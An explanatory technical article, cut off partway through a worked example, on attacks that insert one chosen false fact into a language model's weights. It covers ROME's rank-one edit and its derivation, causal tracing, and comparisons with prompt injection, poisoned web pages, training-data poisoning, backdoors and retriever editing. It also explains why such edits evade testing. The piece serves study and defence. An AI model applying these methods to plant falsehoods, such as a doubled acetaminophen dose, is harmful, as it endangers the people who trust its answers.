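# Targeted misinformation attacks that write false facts into a language model's weights

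## What the attack does, and how a language model stores facts

A targeted misinformation attack changes a language model so that it states one chosen false claim but answers other questions as before. The claim is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Every copy of the model therefore contains the claim and states it in reply to ordinary questions, with no trick wording from the user.

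*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with acetaminophen (the painkiller paracetamol). The maximum dose is 4,000 mg a day, but in the paper's example an altered model gives a user a limit about twice as high. Following that advice would risk serious liver damage. The attacker needs to change only one matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) in one layer of the model, about 1.1% of its weights.

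The user sees a normal answer. The acetaminophen exchange is an invented illustration, but *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, includes real output. The researchers had altered one model to link ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, to low blood pressure. Given the start of a sentence about the drug's efficacy, the model filled in "hypotension", the medical word for low blood pressure, and continued with pharmacology in the tone of a textbook. The passage is muddled, since it also mentions the drug's "hypotensive effects", meaning that the drug lowers blood pressure. Many patients would miss this, though a pharmacist would notice it.

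### Tokens, blocks and weights

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", after which a GPT model predicts "Seattle". To produce a longer answer, software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model's factual claims therefore depend on how it ranks possible next tokens, and an attack has to change the ranking so that, for example, "Rome" comes above "Seattle".

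Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of transformer blocks updates one after another. A block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the text. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, and also called a feed-forward layer) works on one token position at a time. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there:

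$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after block $l$, $a$ is attention's contribution and $m$ is the MLP layer's. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the vector to a bank of sliders, one for each property a token might have. Each block can push the sliders up or down, and later blocks can use whatever earlier ones have set.

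Developers first set the weights in pre-training, where an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as medical questions and answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, change and republish. Han and colleagues expect medicine to rely on such models, because hospitals can run them on site without sending patient data to a company. They write that a group usually downloads a model from a public repository, fine-tunes it and uploads the result for others to use. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that platforms such as Hugging Face let people republish altered models without anyone verifying the changes.

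Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An inserted false fact keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, as in (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Rome). The triple is only the researchers' notation, and the model contains no table of triples. The same triple can be presented as a sentence to complete, an open question or a multiple-choice item.

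### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, and for some years nobody had a good account of what they were for. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory. An MLP layer consists of two matrices with an activation function between them, a simple operation such as replacing every negative number with zero. In the notation that Han and colleagues use, with $W$ for the second matrix, the layer does two things in turn:

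$$k = \sigma(W_1 h), \qquad v = W k$$

The first matrix $W_1$ and the activation function $\sigma$ turn the incoming vector $h$ into a key $k$. The second matrix returns the value $v$ for that key, and the block adds $v$ to the running vector. The key is typically four times as long as $h$, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The "keys" and "values" in attention are unrelated to these.

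Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 247 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. They looked at single entries of $k$, each of which responds to some kind of input and multiplies one column of $W$. For each of 160 of the 65,536 entries, they collected the 25 text fragments that produced the strongest response and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every entry. In the lower layers, the fragments often just ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

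The evidence on the value side was weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether the token that a column of $W$ favoured most was the one that came next in the fragment with the strongest response. This held for up to 3.5% of entries in the upper layers, a small share but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, and almost never in the lower layers. They also found that a typical input activates hundreds of entries at once. In at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every individual entry, so it is mostly a mistake to look for a single "Eiffel Tower neuron".

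Meng and colleagues interpreted the same parts differently, and editing attacks rely on their interpretation. They treat the whole vector $k$ as the key and the whole matrix $W$ as the memory, an idea that dates from the early 1970s. In a small example, keys have only two entries, with $(1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(0, 1)$ for the Colosseum. The first column of $W$ is a vector that stands for Paris, and the second is a vector that stands for Rome. Multiplying $W$ by $(1, 0)$ gives the first column, Paris, and multiplying it by $(0, 1)$ gives the second, Rome. Overwriting the first column with the Rome vector changes the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome and leaves the Colosseum's unchanged.

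Real keys have thousands of entries, and they overlap. In general the memory is a sum over stored pairs, $W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$, and looking up the key $k_i$ gives

$$W k_i = v_i\,(k_i^\top k_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(k_j^\top k_i)$$

The first term is the value that belongs to the key. The second, which engineers call cross-talk, contains part of every other value whose key points in a similar direction. Cross-talk is one reason changing one fact can also disturb facts with similar keys.

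The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in" passes through this machinery roughly as follows.

1. In the early blocks, attention carries the information from "Eiffel" to the last token of the name, "Tower". The vector there now stands for the monument and no longer for towers in general.
2. At that same position, the first matrix of an MLP layer and its activation function turn the vector into a key $k$. The key shifts a little with the text that comes before the name, but it depends mainly on the name itself.
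3. The second matrix returns $v = Wk$, which carries properties of the tower, its city among them. The block adds $v$ to the vector at "Tower".
4. At the last word, "in", attention in later blocks copies over the property that the words "is in" call for. The final step turns the result into probabilities, with "Paris" at the top.

An attacker can make the same key return a value that leads to "Rome" by changing only $W$ in the third step. Meng and colleagues looked there because, when they traced recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the middle MLP layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name.

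The multiplication $v = Wk$ works the same way whether or not the association is true. Beckmann notes that in ordinary training, a model can form wrong links by the same mechanism as correct ones, such as the link from Michael Jordan to basketball, which stays in the weights even while the model is processing something else. An inserted false fact also stays in the weights, and it appears in the model's answers only when a question produces the right key.

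### How far the picture holds

Newer work supports the idea of a memory and undermines the idea of a tidy one. On the supporting side, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, proved that, after a suitable rescaling, an MLP layer is mathematically the same thing as a key-value memory of its stored examples. Their proof covers the gated MLP layers of current models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek:

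$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\big((Ax) \odot \sigma(Gx)\big)$$

In newer models, two matrices, $A$ and $G$, produce the key together (the sign $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry), but a last matrix $B$ still returns the value, so an attacker has the same target as in GPT-2. However, the theorem only covers the layer's form and does not prove that a trained model stores each fact in one such layer.

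Models do not seem to store each fact in a single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give the right answer. They gave the layers outside the set activations from a different name, so that those layers could not help. Most facts required several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most could also be retrieved using a second set of layers. They suggest that an edit works because it intervenes at a step the computation has to pass through, which need not be where the fact is stored. If so, a successful edit may leave much of the information behind the true answer intact elsewhere in the model.

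A model may also use different components to recall the same fact in different question formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched several models for the components needed to recall a given fact in a given format. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, on facts about official languages, switching off the components for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit aimed at one format may miss the others. So a suspect model that correctly answers a multiple-choice question about a drug may still give a wrong answer to an open-ended one.

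*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a search for neurons in early layers that respond to one particular person or thing. The best candidates responded to the same entity under aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. This would help explain why a change tied to a subject can survive rewording. The effect was clear in Qwen2.5-7B but weaker in the six other models.

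### From correcting facts to inserting false ones

Researchers developed the tools for such changes because facts go out of date and retraining a large model to update one fact costs far too much. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) gave the example of the marathon world record in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. When somebody beats Eliud Kipchoge's time, the model's answer should change without affecting its other answers. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) called the task knowledge editing and corrected a model that had named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, the model answered "Windhoek", even when they rephrased the question.

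Researchers tested these methods with falsehoods from the start. Zhu and colleagues took true triples and replaced the object with another of the same kind, for example changing a glacier's location from Antarctica to Asia. Meng and colleagues built a collection of 21,919 test records around false statements because a false answer starts with a low probability. If the model already gives the new answer a fairly high probability, a successful edit proves little. An editing attack uses the same operation to insert a falsehood that the attacker wants other people to believe. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model.

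The attack uses the same operation as an honest correction, so the attacker has the same aims that De Cao and colleagues set for such corrections. Here $f(x; \theta)$ is the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a question $x$, $\theta'$ is the weights after the edit, and $a$ is the false answer the attacker chose.

- The chosen answer appears: $f(x; \theta') = a$. The share of edits that achieve this is the edit success.
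- It appears under other wordings: $f(\hat{x}; \theta') = a$ for every paraphrase $\hat{x}$ of the question.
- Nothing else changes: $f(x'; \theta') = f(x'; \theta)$ for every unrelated question $x'$. The share of such answers that stay the same is the locality.

Youssef and colleagues call the same properties efficacy, generalization and specificity, and argue that they make editing attractive to an attacker. Portability is a further, harder test of whether a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also names the Tiber as the nearest river. An attacker who only wants the model to give a wrong dose may not need portability.

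De Cao and colleagues wanted locality because a company may have analysed and tested a model's answers at length before putting it to use, and a correction should not undo that work. Locality also helps an attacker, because repeating those tests will not reveal the edit unless one of them covers the altered fact.

Locality is also the hard part to achieve. Zhu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on the changed facts alone taught a model those facts but reduced its accuracy on others to almost zero. When they limited the weights to very small changes, the model kept the other facts but did not learn the new ones. If an attacker used plain fine-tuning, a user would notice the errors within a few questions.

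## How it differs from prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoors

Suppose a chatbot gives the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen as 8,000 mg, twice the true figure. An attacker could have put the false dose in the prompt, in a web page that the chatbot looked up, in the model's training text or directly into its weights, and could also have made the false answer depend on a secret phrase. Each route needs different access and leaves a different trace, so a hospital that only searches its prompt logs, or only looks for changes in the model's weights, could miss the cause.

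### One false dose, five routes

Here $f(x; \theta)$ is again the model's answer and $a$ the false one, 8,000 mg. The sign $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text.

- Prompt injection: $f(p \oplus x; \theta) = a$, where $p$ is text that the attacker has got into the prompt.
- False page: $f(d \oplus x; \theta) = a$, where $d$ is a page that search software fetched because it matched the question.
- Poisoned training text: $f(x; \theta') = a$, where $\theta'$ is the result of training on data that includes the attacker's text.
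- Direct weight edit: $f(x; \theta') = a$, where $\theta' = \theta + \Delta$ and the attacker has computed the change $\Delta$ for this purpose.
- Backdoor: $f(x \oplus t; \theta') = a$ but $f(x; \theta') = f(x; \theta)$, where $t$ is a trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may comply. Similarly, a hidden line in a drug leaflet that a patient uploads could make a chatbot give 8,000 mg as the limit. David C thinks developers may never fully prevent this, since the model only predicts the next token and has no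 built-in boundary between data and instructions. The article advises them to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full output and its full input, which would contain the attacker's text.

A false page can mislead a chatbot without containing any instructions. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the web or a document collection and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by hot-dog eating. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims, as Germain recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

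The error did not last everywhere. On 25 February, a commenter under Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that called the article deliberately fake. The post's title is wrong about how this hoax worked. The chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching, since a day is far too short to retrain a large model.

To affect a model through training, the same page has to be in the data when a developer trains the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes one way to get a page into that data. Publishers of training sets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The attacker then has to wait for a training run and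 can't control the filtering or the rest of the data.

An attacker needs access to a model's weights to edit them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but an altered copy directly affects only the people who use it or build on it, so the attacker has to persuade them to download it. Youssef and colleagues imagine a publisher advertising a model as better at summarising news. The claim may be true, but the model also carries malicious edits. They add that staff with access to a company's weights could edit a closed model. The harm can also reach people who never use the model, for example through articles by a journalist who does.

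With a backdoor, the chatbot answers 4,000 mg to nearly everyone and 8,000 mg only when the question contains the trigger. Youssef and colleagues describe a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can always get approval by putting the trigger words in an application. A backdoor is a poor way to misinform the public, because ordinary people will not type the trigger unless the attacker has picked a common one.

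| Route | Access the attacker needs | When it happens | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts | How narrow it is | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A way to get text into the prompt | During use | People whose prompts contain the text | As long as the text stays in the prompt | As narrow as the attacker's wording | The text, in a full input log |
| False page | A page or document that the search will find | During use | Everyone whose question brings up the page | Until the page goes or better sources outrank it | Questions that match the page | The page and the search log |
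| Poisoned training text | A place in the training data | Before or during training | Every user of the trained model | Until the developer retrains or repairs the model | One fact or many topics | The planted text, if the developer kept the data |
| Direct weight edit | The weights | After training | Users of the altered copy and of models built on it | Until somebody replaces or repairs the weights | One fact, with some side effects | A difference from the original weights |
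| Backdoor | The training data or the weights | Before use | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | Until somebody replaces or repairs the weights | Only inputs with the trigger | Planted text or changed weights, but normal answers to ordinary questions |

### Where the routes overlap

Training text that has been poisoned narrowly enough can leave a model with the same false fact as a direct edit to its weights. Poisoning can also have broader effects. Vassilev and colleagues use the term availability poisoning for attacks that make a model worse at everything, which developers can usually notice because its accuracy falls. Other attacks affect a whole group of inputs, for example by making a model unreliable about painkillers in general. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against.

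Even when targeted poisoning and an edit produce the same answers, they should change the weights differently. Youssef and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples to change one fact and can alter every weight in the model. ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, takes one example and changes at most about 1% of the weights. Comparing the model with the original would show concentrated changes after a ROME edit and widely spread changes after training.

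Han and colleagues compared their edit with data poisoning and found the edit better on every measure, including how well it preserved other answers. However, they simulated poisoning by fine-tuning one layer on the false statement. That requires access to the weights, so the experiment compares two ways of altering a model the attacker already controls. It provides little evidence about how well planted web text would work, because an outsider who plants web pages cannot choose the layer, and the planted text competes with all the accurate text about the drug in the training data.

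A backdoor is a kind of behaviour, and an attacker can install it by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights, as BadEdit does. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that only the attacker knows, which testers have no reason to try. The false dose of acetaminophen also appears only when a question mentions a particular word, but that word is the drug's name. Anyone who wants to know the dose has to use it, so a tester who asks about the dose will probably get the false answer. Some attacks are harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues give an example of targeted poisoning in which a model summarises wrongly whenever the query contains a particular word. If that word is common enough, the attack works much like an inserted fact.

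Confusing these attacks can lead to the wrong defence. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Nan, 2026), a review for health researchers, attributes the results of Han and colleagues to adversarial prompts with misleading context, but Han and colleagues changed the model's weights. A hospital that relied on this description might screen what its users type, but the altered model would still give the wrong dose in reply to an innocent question.

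### "Editing attacks" that change no weights

Much of the research literature also uses the term "editing attack" for something closer to prompt injection. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the term and tested three methods under it: ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and in-context editing, which puts the new claim in the prompt. For example, an in-context edit might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then ask where it is, sometimes with worked examples of similar changes. The formula is the same as for prompt injection, $f(p \oplus x; \theta) = a$.

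The broad use of "knowledge editing" comes from research on corrections, where the term covers any method that updates a model's answers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) divides these methods into those that modify parameters (weights) and those that preserve them. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines in-context editing as knowledge editing of a model with frozen parameters. Where the new fact is stored matters a great deal to someone judging whether a model is safe to download, though it may not matter to a company that only wants up-to-date answers.

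The broad definition matters most for claims about models whose weights are closed. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *EditRisk-Bench* that malicious editing works on closed-source models as well as open ones. The models they tested as closed-source were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which are all old now, and R1's weights are in fact public. On these models they used only IKE, MeLLo, DeepEdit and PokeMQA, which they class as in-context methods. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) confirms that IKE, MeLLo and PokeMQA involve no training or parameter updates. So the results show that someone who controls the text a model receives can change its answer, but they are no evidence that an outsider can write a false fact into GPT-4's weights.

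To change a closed model's weights, an attacker needs an insider or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Vassilev and colleagues count such services as a form of control over the model. But the customer supplies training examples and does not choose which weight matrix changes, and the tuned copy normally serves only that customer's applications.

The broad definition also distorts comparisons of attack strength. Across five models, Chen and colleagues got the false answer to direct questions about commonsense claims 76% to 99% of the time with in-context editing and 45% to 90% of the time with ROME. But a model that is given the sentence "Vaccines contain microchips" and then asked what vaccines contain may only be repeating its prompt. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that in-context editing also beat the other methods on questions that reversed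 the new fact, such as which famous tower stands in Rome. That advantage lasts only while the claim is in the prompt, and the model's context length limits how many claims fit.

Some of in-context editing's advantage comes from how researchers classify the methods. Mao and colleagues credit in-context editing with near-perfect success, but on single-step questions those scores come from WISE, which Youssef and colleagues describe as storing new facts in a separate cache. IKE, which works only through the prompt, did clearly worse.

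In-context edits are still a danger where a company resells access to a model and users never see the final prompt. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tested whether a user could detect such an edit without seeing the prompt. They trained a simple classifier on the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, because earlier work had found that models assign higher probabilities to their answers after an edit. On GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier reached an F1 score (which penalises both missed edits and false alarms) of 83% to 86%. However, the unedited examples contained only the question, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise any long text placed before the question.

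In the same study, GPT-J's original first choice was still among its ten most likely tokens in more than 60% of cases after the false claim was added to the prompt. The researchers recovered over 80% of the original answers in several models by adding specially trained tokens between the false claim and the question. This was possible because the weights had not changed. After a weight edit, removing or neutralising text in the prompt does not bring the old answer back.

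### Editing the search component

A RAG system contains another model besides the one that writes the answer. This model, the retriever, turns the question $x$ and each document $d$ into vectors and ranks the documents by how closely the vectors point in the same direction:

$$s(x, d) = \cos\big(g_\phi(x),\, g_\phi(d)\big)$$

In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted knowledge editing to change a retriever's weights so that, for chosen questions, passages with a false claim rank above accurate ones. The attacker can alter the retriever, for example by republishing a modified open-source one, but cannot change the model that writes the answer. The attacker may have added the false passage to the collection, or it may already have been there.

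They attacked 100 questions in each of three collections and counted the malicious passages among the top five results. The average rose from 1.87 to 4.84 on MS MARCO and from 2.65 to 4.93 on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA it was already 4.72 before the attack, so the edit could add little, and it rose to 5.00. These counts measure how many malicious passages the answering model receives, but the model could still disregard a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training.

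This is a borderline case because the attacker edits weights, but only to make the retriever favour a document that contains the false dose. Deleting the document should remove the false answer, and installing a clean retriever removes the document's advantage. Inspecting the answering model's weights will reveal nothing wrong. The attack therefore belongs with false pages, although the attacker has also tampered with the search. It can be harder to spot than an ordinary poisoned document because the passage does not need the unnatural wording that some attacks use to rank highly and that filters can detect.

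### Whether editing adds a new risk

Unedited language models also make false and biased statements, but Youssef and colleagues argue that edits can be more targeted and more severe than these ordinary errors. They also argue that many ways of screening for bias and misinformation look for systematic patterns, which an edited model may not show. They are responding to the objection that editing adds no new risk and only amplifies dangers that users already have to guard against.

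Unedited models make mistakes, but they seldom make the particular mistake that an attacker wants. Chen and colleagues tested five models before and after editing them with ROME. For commonsense claims such as the one about microchips, the models gave the chosen false answer to between 1% and 5% of direct questions before editing and between 45% and 90% afterwards. For obscure scientific claims, the rate rose from at most 2% to between 52% and 83%.

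The objection is stronger for bias. Chen and colleagues described two new students, a girl and a boy, and asked for the gender of the one who was poor at maths, which the text did not specify. On such gender questions, the unedited models already gave the biased answer in 12% to 76% of cases. Editing with ROME raised this to between 88% and 96%. In the model that started at 76%, the edit mostly strengthened an existing bias.

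Youssef and colleagues give no experimental evidence for their claim about screening, but a rough calculation supports it. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions at random from a pool of 100,000 about drugs, and an attacker has altered the model's answer to one question in the pool. The test has a 1% chance of including that question. If the model also gets 5% of drug questions wrong for ordinary reasons, the tester will see about 50 errors, and one more would not stand out. Mao and colleagues also found that scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed after a handful of edits.

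The reply does not hold for every edit. Chen and colleagues found that injecting one sentence about women and maths could make a model more biased on other questions about gender, and even on questions about race. A standard bias test could detect that. Weight edits also tend to change more than the one intended fact. In tests by Mao and colleagues, about half or more of the answers that ROME should have left alone changed. A tester could find such side effects, though probably not with a general benchmark.

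How much risk an edit adds depends on how people use the model. A nurse who looks up every dose in a trusted reference will catch the 8,000 mg whether it came from an attacker or an ordinary error, so the objection is right in that case. An organisation that tests a model once and then trusts its answers has no such safeguard. Even users who notice a wrong answer may put it down to an "AI mistake" and never suspect that somebody planted it, as Youssef and colleagues point out.

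## Changing one fact in one layer: the rank-one edit

Overwriting one column of the matrix to change a fact, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example, leaves other facts unchanged only if keys do not overlap. Real keys overlap, so Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to store a new value for one key while changing the layer's output on ordinary text as little as possible. Han and colleagues used ROME's formula in their medical attack.

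The edit adds to the matrix $W$ the product of a single column $a$ and a single row $b^\top$. For any incoming key $q$, the layer then returns

$$(W + ab^\top)\,q = Wq + a\,(b^\top q)$$

The term $b^\top q$ is a number that measures how well the key $q$ matches the row $b^\top$. The edit multiplies the fixed column $a$ by this number and adds the result to the output. Ideally the number is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and close to 0 for everything else. In GPT-2 XL, $W$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10 million entries. The edit can change all of them, but the 8,000 numbers in $a$ and $b$ are enough to describe it.

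To make such an edit, Meng and colleagues choose a layer, compute the key for the subject, search for a value that produces the new answer, and then calculate the change to $W$.

### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose the layer with an experiment they call causal tracing. They garbled the subject's name and measured which of the model's internal vectors could restore the correct answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times.

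1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first block. The probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_*$.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, from one layer and one token position. The probability is now $P_{*,h}$.

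The difference is the indirect effect of that vector:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,h}[\text{Seattle}] - P_*[\text{Seattle}]$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately. At that token, MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

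The researchers edited layer 18, at the centre of the wide region where MLP layers had the most effect. Restoring one MLP layer's contribution alone generally did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The experiment therefore pointed to the middle of the network but could not show that a particular layer held the fact.

The last token of the subject's name is not always the important one. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than "Electric".

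### Finding the key and the value

Meng and colleagues take the key $k$ at the last token of the subject's name, here "Tower". The key shifts a little with the preceding words, so they have the model generate several short texts, put the name after each, and average the resulting keys. The average should match the tower's key in most sentences that mention the tower.

The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector will make later blocks answer "Rome". Meng and colleagues find one by trial. They force the layer's output at "Tower" to equal a candidate vector $z$, let the rest of the model run, and look at the prediction. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains models, then adjusts $z$ step by step to reduce a penalty with two parts. For the Eiffel Tower the search is, in simplified form,

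$$v^* = \arg\min_z \Big[ -\log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big) \Big]$$

where $p$ is "The Eiffel Tower is in", $p'$ is "The Eiffel Tower is a", and $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The first part shrinks as "Rome" becomes more likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. It keeps the model completing "The Eiffel Tower is a" with words such as "landmark". The weights stay as they are throughout the search.

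The second part is there because a vector chosen only to produce "Rome" might erase other information that the layer's output at "Tower" can carry, such as the fact that the tower is a tower. Meng and colleagues call this damage essence drift. After they used a form of fine-tuning to teach GPT-2 XL that Liberty Island is in Scotland, the model wrote about the island as a university campus. ROME reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. After a ROME edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the same model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

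Han and colleagues describe the search slightly differently. They start from the value $v$ that the layer already returns and look for an addition $\delta$ that makes the false statement most likely, so that $v^* = v + \delta$. Their printed objective includes only the part that promotes the false answer. They call their attack gradient-based, which is true of this search, but the change to the weights is then found in a single calculation.

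Because the key belongs to the subject, the new association works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A tester who suspects a false claim about a drug should therefore name the drug in the question, because asking which drug has a certain property may not bring up the claim.

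### The smallest change that stores the new pair

Let $W^*$ be the edited matrix and $\Delta = W^* - W$ the change. The edited layer has to return the new value for the tower's key, $W^*k = v^*$, which is the same as

$$\Delta k = r, \qquad \text{where } r = v^* - Wk$$

The vector $r$ is the difference between the output the attacker wants and the layer's current output. Many matrices $\Delta$ satisfy this equation, but they affect other inputs differently. ROME uses the one that least changes the layer's outputs on ordinary text.

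To measure disturbance, take a random token from ordinary text and call its key $q$. The edit moves the layer's output for that token by $\Delta q$. The average squared length of this movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta q\|^2 = \text{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top), \qquad \text{where } C = \mathbb{E}[qq^\top]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over ordinary text and $\text{tr}$ the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second-moment matrix $C$ summarises which keys ordinary text produces. Each diagonal entry is the average square of one entry of the key, so it is large for entries that are often strongly active. The other entries of $C$ show which parts of the key tend to be active together. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys, collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They used every token in the text, not only the names of things.

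The task is now to minimise $\text{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top)$ subject to $\Delta k = r$. The standard method for such problems introduces a vector of multipliers $\lambda$ for the condition:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top) - \lambda^\top(\Delta k - r)$$

At the minimum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\Delta$ is zero. This gives $\Delta C = \lambda k^\top$, and therefore, since $C$ is symmetric,

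$$\Delta = \lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

This is already a column times a row. Nothing in the problem required the change to have rank one. It comes out that way because there is only one key to satisfy. Putting $\Delta$ back into the condition $\Delta k = r$ gives $\lambda = r / \big((C^{-1}k)^\top k\big)$, and with it the update:

$$W^* - W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The disturbance is a bowl-shaped function of $\Delta$, so this solution is the minimum.

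The formula also shows what happens to every other input. A key $q$ gets the shift $r$ multiplied by

$$s(q) = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top q}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The share $s$ is exactly 1 for the tower's own key and should be near 0 for an unrelated key. Keys that resemble the tower's can get a noticeable share because of cross-talk, so an edit that doesn't change the answers to random questions may still affect answers about similar subjects. This is why Meng and colleagues tested their edits on neighbours of the subject, which for the Eiffel Tower would be other places in Paris, such as the Louvre.

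Meng and colleagues derived the formula slightly differently. They assumed that $W$ was already the best memory, in the least-squares sense, for a set of old keys and values, and looked for the best memory that also contained the new pair. Nobody knows whether ordinary training produces such a matrix. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derived the same update without this assumption, requiring only that the edited layer's outputs for a set of preserved keys stay close to its present ones. This also preserves any mistakes in those outputs, which suits an attacker who wants the model to behave as before.

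### A worked example

Suppose that keys and values have two entries each and that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v^* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, the layer returns every key unchanged. A sample of five tokens, four with the key $(1,0)$ and one with the key $(0,1)$, would give this $C$ if $C$ is the sum of the products $qq^\top$. Using the sum instead of the average doesn't change the edit, because $C^{-1}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so any constant factor cancels.

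The gap is $r = v^* - Wk = (2,0) - (1,1) = (1,-1)$.

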